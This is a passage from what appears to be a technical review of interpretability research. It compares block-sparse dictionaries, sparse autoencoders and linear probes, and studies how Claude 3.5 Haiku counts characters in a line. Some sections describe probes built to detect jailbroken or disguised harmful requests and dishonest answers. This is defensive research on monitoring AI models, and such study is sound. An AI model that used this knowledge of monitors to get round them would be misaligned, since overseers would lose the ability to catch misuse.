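They then ran the whole procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 features, which has about 537 million pairs of features. Temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate groups. The procedure also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They found that the best way to see the shape of a known group is to project the activations onto the flat space that its decoder directions span. Using the features' strengths as coordinates gave a less faithful picture.

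Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". Many features have mixed roles, such as the ones in Llama that respond to the final digit of a year in every decade. These features link distant parts of a curve, and their couplings to the rest of the group differ in sign, so the couplings do not form clean groups under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama, which means the method is least reliable on the kind of dictionary that researchers actually have.

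In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying similar couplings on several dictionaries for image models without much success.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary itself. Their team overlaps heavily with that of Bhalla and colleagues. In their block-sparse featurizer, each unit is a block of b directions, and its output is a list of b coordinates, z_g, instead of a single strength. The reconstruction is still a sum:

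x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Here z_g D_g adds up the directions in block g, each multiplied by its coordinate. The aim is to minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of blocks with ‖z_g‖ > 0)

where ‖z_g‖ is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Finding the exact minimum would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. In the simplest version, an encoder therefore calculates the coordinates of every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖, and sets all the others to zero. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error.

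This rule keeps the number of active concepts small but doesn't favor any position within a concept. Suppose a block holds the weekday circle. A point at angle θ has coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ), and this vector has length r for every θ, so whether the block is on depends on how strongly a weekday is present, not on which day it is. The sum penalty of an ordinary SAE does depend on position, which encourages tiling.

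The coordinates can also be negative, so two directions can reach every point of the plane they span. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the length ‖z_g‖, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. To read a block, researchers use ‖z_g‖ as the strength of the concept and apply PCA to the block's outputs to see the positions.

Fel and colleagues trained three versions. The simplest, called Vanilla, has separate encoder and decoder weights. With a block size of one, it is a TopK SAE that also allows negative strengths. The Grassmannian version uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder, and keeps the directions within each block at right angles to one another. The Group Lasso version replaces the fixed k with a penalty on the sum of the lengths ‖z_g‖.

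### Recovery of known manifolds

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues built activations in 128 dimensions from 128 known factors. Half the factors were straight lines, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four factors. The factors' ambient subspaces have about 240 dimensions in total, so the data involved superposition, unlike the data in the earlier synthetic test by Bhalla and colleagues.

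For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that block alone could reconstruct. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and an oracle given the true subspaces scored 0.99. A standard SAE scored about 0.53, even though it was allowed as many features per factor as the factor had ambient dimensions.

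These scores show how well blocks perform under favourable conditions. Fel and colleagues generated the data as a sparse sum of low-dimensional shapes, the structure a block-sparse dictionary assumes, and reported each method at its best settings.

Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the test on very similar data. Their main setting had 256 Grassmannian blocks of three directions each, with four blocks active. They also applied two methods for grouping an SAE's features after training. One, partial correlation, measures how two features are related after accounting for the others, much as an Ising coupling does. In the second column of the table, some concepts tend to occur together.

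| Method | R², independent concepts | R², correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When concepts were independent, grouping features recovered much of what the SAE had fragmented. Grouping did worse when concepts occurred together, because features that are active together may then belong to different concepts. This co-occurrence did not affect the blocks.

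They still split some curves. In ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, straight lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block, while other shapes were sometimes divided between two. The two blocks tended to hold different dimensions of the shape, at right angles to each other, rather than different stretches of it. Every factor fitted into one block in at least one run. Neither halving nor doubling the number of blocks prevented the splits. Increasing the number of active blocks from four to eight split every factor.

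Jerpelea and Ananthram could not fully explain the splits but found a partial remedy. Their selection rule goes through the blocks from largest to smallest ‖z_g‖ and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. This rule raised the proportion of factors recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90. In two real image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

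### Description length

With real activations, nobody knows the true factors, and reconstruction error is no substitute, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

total bits = (which blocks are on) + (their coordinates) + (the remaining error) + (a share of the dictionary)

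Specifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For 32 of 8,192 blocks, this is about 298 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 96 directions individually out of 24,576 would take about 902 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to encode, but they have more coordinates to encode.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3 and fixed reconstruction accuracy at 80% of the variance, which they had found was enough for classifying images and outlining objects. For the Grassmannian version, blocks always gave a shorter description than single directions, and the best block size was between two and four. For the Vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes at least as good. The differences near the best size were small, and they trusted the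 general advantage of moderate blocks more than any particular size.

They also used a statistic called the stable rank to measure how many dimensions each block effectively used. It is 1 if all of a block's outputs lie along one direction and b if they are spread evenly over all b of the block's dimensions. The average was about three, even in blocks of 16 dimensions.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found a different average, about 5.3 for blocks of 16, in MolmoAct2, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. To redirect the robot to another object, researchers had to edit an average of 20 blocks of three directions in the image tokens, compared with 36 SAE features. Researchers had fewer units to inspect with the blocks, but the blocks contained 61 directions in total and reproduced less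 of the intended effect (85% against 97%).

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues also tested blocks on a well-studied example in interpretability, the curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and together they span the full 360°, with some gaps. An earlier SAE had found features that filled most of the gaps, but each feature still covered only part of the range.

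A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. The researchers then rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's output into waves. The wave with one cycle per rotation accounted for 59% of the variance, the wave with two cycles for 18%, and the wave with three for 12%. A wave with two cycles has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version, which would explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to both.

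As a control, Fel and colleagues kept the one-cycle part of the input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength. The waves with two and three cycles then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so noise cannot explain them.

However, noise that jumps from one orientation to the next is a weak comparison, because smooth, shifted responses produce waves by themselves, as in Shinn's phantom oscillations. Here each wave's share would depend only on the width and shape of the neurons' responses. The extra waves are therefore not evidence that the network represents anything beyond smooth, overlapping responses to orientation. The block does show that one unit can hold the whole set of orientations, which the SAE had divided among many.

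### Other dictionaries for curved concepts

Some alternatives also use units with several dimensions but combine them differently. A mixture of factor analysers divides the space of activations into local regions and describes each with a centre and a few directions. It assumes that every activation comes from one region, so, like SpaDE, it would need a separate region for each combination of weekday and language. Fel and colleagues measured a recovery of 0.38 for this method on their synthetic sums. With the same learned directions, recovery rose to 0.88 when they added several regions together instead of choosing one. Fel and colleagues designed a competing method, and their data suits it. But Bhalla and colleagues also found that the mixture explained only about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations.

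SMixAE, which was designed for language models and arranges features in groups, scored 0.71 on the same synthetic data. Its score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected groups by their length.

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, use features that are products of two linear readings of the activation, as in (u·x)(v·x). Sums of such products can describe curved shapes directly. For example, (e₁·x)² + (e₂·x)² has the same value everywhere on a circle centred at zero in the plane of e₁ and e₂, so it can signal that a weekday is present, whichever day it is. Products alone cannot distinguish opposite points on the circle, because they have the same value at x and −x.

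Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, replaced linear reconstruction with clustering. Their method, nonlinear concept discovery, compresses activations to 50 dimensions while keeping close neighbours close, then treats each dense cluster as a concept. They applied it to 100,000 tokens per model in nine models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. The clusters covered a median of 45% of the tokens, with coverage falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The method classed the remaining tokens as noise.

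Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models. In Qwen, for example, English sentences and their Mandarin translations shared more clusters than unrelated sentences did. This difference was smaller in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2. Because the method clusters whole activations, it does not separate the concepts that add up to one activation. A dense cluster can have any shape, so finding one is not evidence of a curve.

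*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) keeps the blocks but uses the objects in images to guide what each block learns. Of the four methods the paper compared, GGF produced blocks with the most consistent specific meanings.

### Block size, language models and false manifolds

A dictionary with one block size cannot suit all concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that each represented up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. They then trained a dictionary that mixed one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks and tried four ways of selecting blocks, all of which failed. Selecting blocks by the length of their coordinate vectors favoured large blocks, because vectors with more coordinates tend to be longer. Dividing the length by √b, where b is the number of dimensions in the block, favoured small blocks instead. Training did not find a good assignment of concepts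 to blocks, even though one would have had a lower loss, because moving a concept between blocks temporarily raises the loss.

Most of the evidence for blocks comes from models that process images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are the wrong unit for language, where concepts may be hierarchical or depend on the order of the text. Blocks may also help less with language models, since Michaud and colleagues saw fewer signs of tiling in Gemma's dictionaries than in an image model's.

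The hardest problem is telling a real manifold from a convenient grouping. Features that exclude each other need not lie on a common scale. Features for different capital cities, for example, may exclude each other as consistently as features for different temperatures. The block objective doesn't favor curves either. Fel and colleagues derived it by assuming that an active concept is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball, so it counts a circle, a filled disk and two crossing lines as one block each.

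The selection rule can even create a ring. Suppose that a block holds two unrelated concepts whose strengths follow independent normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the block is on only when ‖z_g‖ exceeds 2. The block is then on for 13.5% of tokens, and 90% of these active points lie between 2 and 2.93 from the centre, so a plot of them looks like a circle. Plotting the coordinates before the selection step would reveal the mistake, because the points would fill the middle. For a quantity with known values, such as the day or the temperature, researchers can also check whether the angle predicts the value on held-out examples. They have no such labels for a curve that nobody has named, so they have to test it by moving the activation along the curve and observing the model's output.

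## Detecting a known concept: probes and dictionaries compared

Both tools can predict whether a text has a labelled property, such as being spam, so researchers can score them on the same examples. With a dictionary, they use the labels only to pick the relevant features. Most of these tests use yes-or-no labels, which suit features that are either on or off. The results therefore give little direct evidence about curved representations, but they show how well a dictionary preserves a concept that people can name.

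### The test on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each text, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

To build an SAE probe, they passed these activations through a published SAE and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They hoped that a classifier using a few meaningful features would overfit less than one using thousands of raw coordinates. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

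Kantamneni and colleagues tested so many versions of each tool that some SAE probe was bound to get the best test score on some datasets by luck. They therefore simulated two practitioners, one with SAE probes available and one without, who each picked the method with the best validation score before looking at the test score. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner with SAE probes picked one on 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered the average test AUC.

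They had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with translated or altered test texts | Logistic regression usually better |

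In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but did not indicate that the feature missed the phrase in French.

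An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also used all the tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use all the tokens too, through an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each one, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that did not.

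The scarce-data test reduced both classes together. People who monitor a model for rare misbehaviour are more likely to have thousands of ordinary examples and only a few bad ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that situation, with spam emails and dishonest answers as the positive examples. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers. With 50 or more positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared.

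### Harmful requests in new forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar findings in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. To make it difficult, they added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training.

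The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new forms. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features fit it and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new forms. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to test whether the SAE had lost relevant information. On familiar kinds of request, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on the new forms they scored 0.048 lower. An SAE can therefore lose relevant information without an ordinary held-out test revealing the loss.

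Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did worse. The model might have no simple representation of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it, or the SAE might have failed to learn the relevant concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes the first possibility by using artificial activations in which every concept has a known direction. On the 4,096 most frequent concepts, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. So a gap can arise even when every concept is a single direction, but this does not establish the cause in Gemma.

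The DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs after these and other negative results, though it did not consider SAEs useless. It was surprised by how well a low-compute linear probe worked. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, continued the research on probes by comparing existing and new probe designs with classifiers based on language models.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so each already had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the test texts were misleading because they used a related word with a different meaning.

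For steering, the researchers added each method's direction to the activations while the model answered a question. A language model rated whether the answer contained the concept, addressed the question and was fluent. The overall score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
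| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The benchmark is known as a poor result for SAEs largely because of the last row. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the feature, as many as the probe had, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the shortfall therefore came from descriptions that did not match what the features respond to, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better descriptions might help. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which means many of these concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. So a score of 0.917 is weak evidence that a feature represents the concept itself.

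The linear probe detected concepts better than either SAE method but steered worse than both. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later reported that SAE features steer almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, if researchers use labelled data to select and describe the features. LoRA scored 0.615 for steering on AxBench, so the choice of features makes a large difference to steering too.

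### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the tests behind these negative results use SAEs for the wrong job. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs are more useful, they argue, for finding concepts the researcher has not named. Their main example is a study that looked for concepts in news headlines that predict how many readers click. Researchers could not train probes for these concepts without knowing them beforehand, but a dictionary provides thousands of candidates to test. The search for circular features in GPT-2, described earlier, also used a dictionary this way.

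They also explain why a dictionary should be at a disadvantage on known concepts. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and in practice they contain less than the activation does.

Even the negative studies offer some support for this position. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected this and other differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's success.

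Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, where the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. This weakens the claim that such discoveries require a dictionary. However, a dictionary can show several separate reasons why two classes differ, which a probe combines into a single direction.

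In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. Three language models re-examined 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have been worse on the undisputed ones. A feature learned without the labels can therefore help find errors in them even if it is not a better classifier overall.

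SAE probes can help find a dataset's shortcuts and still rely on them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied malicious-prompt detection and found that classifiers built on SAE features also relied on differences between datasets. A researcher still has to inspect the features and decide which ones are irrelevant.

### Personal data in customer messages

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the strongest practical result in favour of SAE probes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. It could not use customers' messages for training because it had to protect their privacy, so Goodfire trained the classifiers on artificial messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

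To find personal data in messages, a classifier labelled every token using either Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations or 32,768 SAE features. The SAE probes found more of the personal data than the probes on raw activations, and they lost less accuracy when moved from artificial to real messages. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use, and they also did better than attention probes.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger, the task was to label tokens instead of whole texts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which the model handles less well than English. The SAE also had only eight features per activation dimension, compared with 32 in most earlier work, so it may have split concepts into fewer narrow features. On English data alone, the SAE probes did not do better, which suggests that the language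 mattered.

The type of classifier may also have contributed. The SAE probe used a random forest and the main activation probe used boosted decision trees, both of which usually split the data on one coordinate at a time. This suits SAE features, which often have individual meanings, better than residual stream axes, which don't. But the attention probe on raw activations doesn't have this limitation and still did worse than the SAE probe, so the trees are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

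A small fine-tuned language model did as well as the SAE probes when the test required the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when a partial match was enough. Goodfire prefers probes mainly because one model can serve many of them with little extra compute, which is also true of ordinary activation probes. The result shows that SAE features can generalise better than raw activations on some tasks, but it comes from a single deployment by a company that develops these methods.

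### Representation and readability

So far, the evidence mostly favours linear probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose superposition paper is discussed in the first section, argue that both tools have a deeper problem. Features cannot add information to an activation, but a nonlinear calculation can recover information that a linear probe misses. The poor results of SAEs therefore do not show that linear probes are good enough.

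Their argument relies on the distinction between representing concepts linearly and reading them linearly, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* puts into formulas. If the activation is the usual sum of directions aⱼ with strengths zⱼ, the concepts are linearly readable when each has a fixed probe whose output is always close to that concept's strength. For concept i, the probe bᵢ gives

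bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active concepts. This sum is the interference, and a good probe has to keep it small.

Suppose k concepts are active and the error must stay below ε. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, so each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow roughly with k². The paper proves that cleverly chosen directions cannot do much better.

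A nonlinear method can use the fact that few concepts are active, which reduces the growth to roughly k. With the unknown constants set to one, the two formulas give the dimensions quoted earlier for a million possible concepts with 100 active:

nonlinear: k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

linear: (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.6) × 9.2 ≈ 20,000

where m is the number of possible concepts. The limit mainly concerns how many concepts are active together. If that number stays fixed, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the number of concepts that linear probes can read still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

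The 20,000 also guarantees a small error for every possible combination of concepts, including the most unfavourable. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels because some is positive and some is negative. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a linear method then needs a number of dimensions that grows only with k log m. With the constants specified in Vompa's formula, keeping every one of the million errors below 0.5 with 99% probability requires about 15,300 dimensions. Setting the constants to one gives about 1,400, well within the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model, but this simplified estimate cannot settle whether 4,096 are enough.

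The same model helps explain how a linear probe can score almost perfectly even when there are too few dimensions. With random directions, 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts of strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a probe for one concept makes a mistake on only about 0.07% of texts. But at the same error rate, reading all million concepts from one text produces about 700 false detections alongside the 100 concepts that are present.

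A benchmark tests the first task, but an SAE has to do something closer to the second. Its encoder is a set of linear probes with a bias and a ReLU added to each, and these additions hardly increase the number of concepts the set can read.

### A new combination of three concepts

Interference may not cancel when a probe is applied to a new combination of concepts, because training only teaches the probe to avoid interference that occurs in its examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts represented in two dimensions, with two concepts active at a time. The training examples pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test examples pair the first with the third.

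Suppose that the concepts are medicine, French and crime, with strengths m, f and c between 0 and 1, and that their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Every activation is then

x = (m − c, f − c)

and the probe has to decide whether m is above 0.5.

The training texts are medical texts and crime reports, all in French. In the medical texts, c is 0, so the first coordinate equals m. In the crime reports, m is 0, so the first coordinate is −c, which is never positive. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 therefore classifies every training text correctly. Held-out texts of the same two kinds would not reveal any problem either.

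An English report of a poisoning, with m = 0.9 and c = 0.7, has the activation (0.2, −0.7). The probe wrongly classifies it as non-medical because the first coordinate is below 0.5. On this new combination, the probe measures m − c. If m and c are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, and it finds only a quarter of the medical texts.

More varied training data would not be enough, because no straight boundary works for all three combinations. A French medical text with m = 0.6 and f = 1 lies at (0.6, 1), and an English text with m = 0.6 and c = 1 lies at (−0.4, −1). Their midpoint is (0.1, 0), which is also the activation for a text with m = 0.1 and nothing else. Any straight boundary that puts the first two texts on the medical side puts the third there too.

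Yet the activation still determines all three strengths, as long as at most two are active and none is negative. For the poisoning report, the second coordinate is −0.7, and only crime can make it negative, so crime must be active. The first coordinate is 0.2, and only medicine can make it positive, so medicine must be active too. French is therefore inactive, and the other strengths are c = 0.7 and m = 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. This calculation is nonlinear because the formula for the strengths depends on which concepts are active.

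### Sparse coding for each input

Classical sparse coding carries out this kind of search separately for every activation. Given a dictionary, it looks for the strengths that minimise almost the same loss an ordinary SAE minimises in training. An SAE instead uses one learned encoder to calculate the strengths for each new input in a single step.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that starts with all strengths at zero. At each step, it adjusts the strengths to bring the reconstruction closer to the activation, shrinks them all a little, and sets the smallest to zero. When the dictionary was unknown, they alternated between finding the strengths for the training activations and adjusting the directions to improve the reconstructions.

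They compared the methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, again keeping some combinations of concepts for the test. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary classified about 92% of the new combinations correctly, and a linear probe classified 83%. With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate even with 10,000 concepts. The new combinations therefore contained enough information to classify them accurately, but the linear probe could not use all of it. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

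An SAE could fail because its encoder finds the wrong strengths or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To test which, the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that searches for the strengths. This hardly improved the results. They also found that many of the learned directions were far from the true ones. They concluded that the encoder has problems, but that the dictionary is the main obstacle, because even a good search cannot find the right strengths if the directions are wrong.

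*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this diagnosis. In its tests on artificial data, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Vompa proposes an SAE whose encoder corrects its estimate over several steps. This is meant to improve how the SAE estimates feature strengths, so it would still depend on learning good directions.

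More data helped the classical method but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the correlation between the classical method's features and the true concepts from about 0.5 to 0.98. But the method broke down as the number of concepts grew. With 5,000 concepts, its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and it did worse than the linear probe on new combinations, so it is not yet a solution for a language model that may represent millions of concepts. The artificial concepts were also all single directions. For a concept on a circle, many sets of directions can be equally good, so it is less clear what a wrong direction would be.

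On real text, the differences were much smaller. The researchers used eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, and repeated each test with three random seeds. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each dictionary, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding for each input | 95.79 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 95.62 |
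| TopK SAE | 94.63 |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. It led the probe by fewer than two correct answers per thousand texts. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the linear probe both scored 92.21%.

These datasets do not test the prediction that linear probes fail on new combinations of concepts, because their test texts have the same kinds of combinations as their training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that deliberately keeps some combinations out of training. For the example above, researchers using such a benchmark would train a probe for medicine on French medical texts and French crime reports, and test it on English reports of poisonings.

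## Both tools on one task: how a model counts characters in a line

Benchmarks score probes and dictionaries separately. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used both on the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it represents the number of characters in the current line of text, which it needs to predict where the line will end.

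### The task

Much of the text that language models train on, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has a maximum line length. To predict a line break, a model has to estimate how long the current line is, how long lines in this text can be, and whether the next word still fits. Its input is a list of tokens that includes neither these lengths nor the number of characters in each token.

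In the researchers' main example, lines can hold 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number had been 50, the next word would have been "tin", which would have fit because it brings the line to only 46.

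To get many lines with known lengths, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed limit, which they varied from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every limit. The synthetic text also gave them the true character count, line width and remaining space for every token, which they could use as labels for probes.

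### From probes to an attribution graph

The researchers first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, partly to test whether they needed a dictionary. They made little progress. They had not thought to separate the character count from the line width, so they trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They also did not expect the model to represent the line width only on newline tokens, and they began with regression probes that had a single output.

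They then used a crosscoder with 10 million features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's calculation on one prompt. Each node is a feature active on a particular token, and each arrow estimates how much one feature raises or lowers another feature or the score of a possible next token. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line fed into features for the distance from the end of the line. Those features, along with features for the word "aluminum", raised the score of a line break.

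The graph separated the variables that the first probes had mixed together, but the features were still hard to interpret. The researchers saw dozens that were "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text", and reading examples of text that activated them did not reveal how they differed. They could tell the features apart only after running the model on the synthetic text and comparing each feature's activity with the known counts and widths. So the dictionary suggested which quantities to look for, but the researchers needed labelled data to establish what each feature measured.

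### Four descriptions of the same count

Once they knew what to look for, the researchers described the character count in four ways.

| Description | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Regression of the count on the activation after layer 1 | R² of 0.985 |
| Features | Average strength of each crosscoder feature at each count | Ten features, each active over a range of counts |
| Curve | PCA on the average layer 2 activation for each count from 1 to 150 | Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance |
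| Classifiers | A softmax classifier with separate weights for each of the 150 counts | Root mean squared error of 5 characters; six dimensions hold 82% of the variance of the weights |

If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5.3 characters, close to that of the 150 classifiers. Someone who only wanted to read off the count would therefore gain little from the more elaborate methods. But the score does not show that the count lies on a curve, and the curve explains the later steps of the calculation.

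The ten features overlap, and two of them are active for most counts. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, much as animals' brains represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The features therefore mark points along the curve, and the relative strengths of two neighbouring features give a position between them.

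Ten features is more than compact capture would allow for a curve in six dimensions, and it fits the tiling that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Yet crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. On a closed circle, a dictionary's directions can all rotate together without any loss, but a line of text has a fixed starting point, which the researchers suspect determines where the features fall. They did see some splitting, though. For example, three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one was more active on long lines and another near the end of the line.

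Interpreting the shape of the curve requires more caution, because a plot of a long random walk would also show smooth waves. The curve looks like a helix in the first three principal components and like a more complicated twist in the next three. These six components hold 95% of the variance, but by the formula given earlier, they would hold about 91% for a long random walk. The stronger evidence that Haiku uses the curve comes from its attention heads and from interventions.

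### Why the count needs extra dimensions

One reason for bending the representation is to keep nearby counts distinguishable. The model can tell 41 characters from 42 only if the points for those counts are further apart than the noise. A straight line with 150 well-separated points would have to be very long, so the count would sometimes dominate the activation. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before each step uses them, which would undo much of the benefit of a longer line.

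A simple calculation shows how much bending helps. Suppose that the part of the activation for the count can have a length of at most 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. Spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. Now use four dimensions and add a second wave that goes around five times as fast:

p(i) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) ÷ √2, where θ = 360° × i/150

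Every point still has a length of 1, but neighbours are now 0.151 apart, 11 times as far as on the line.

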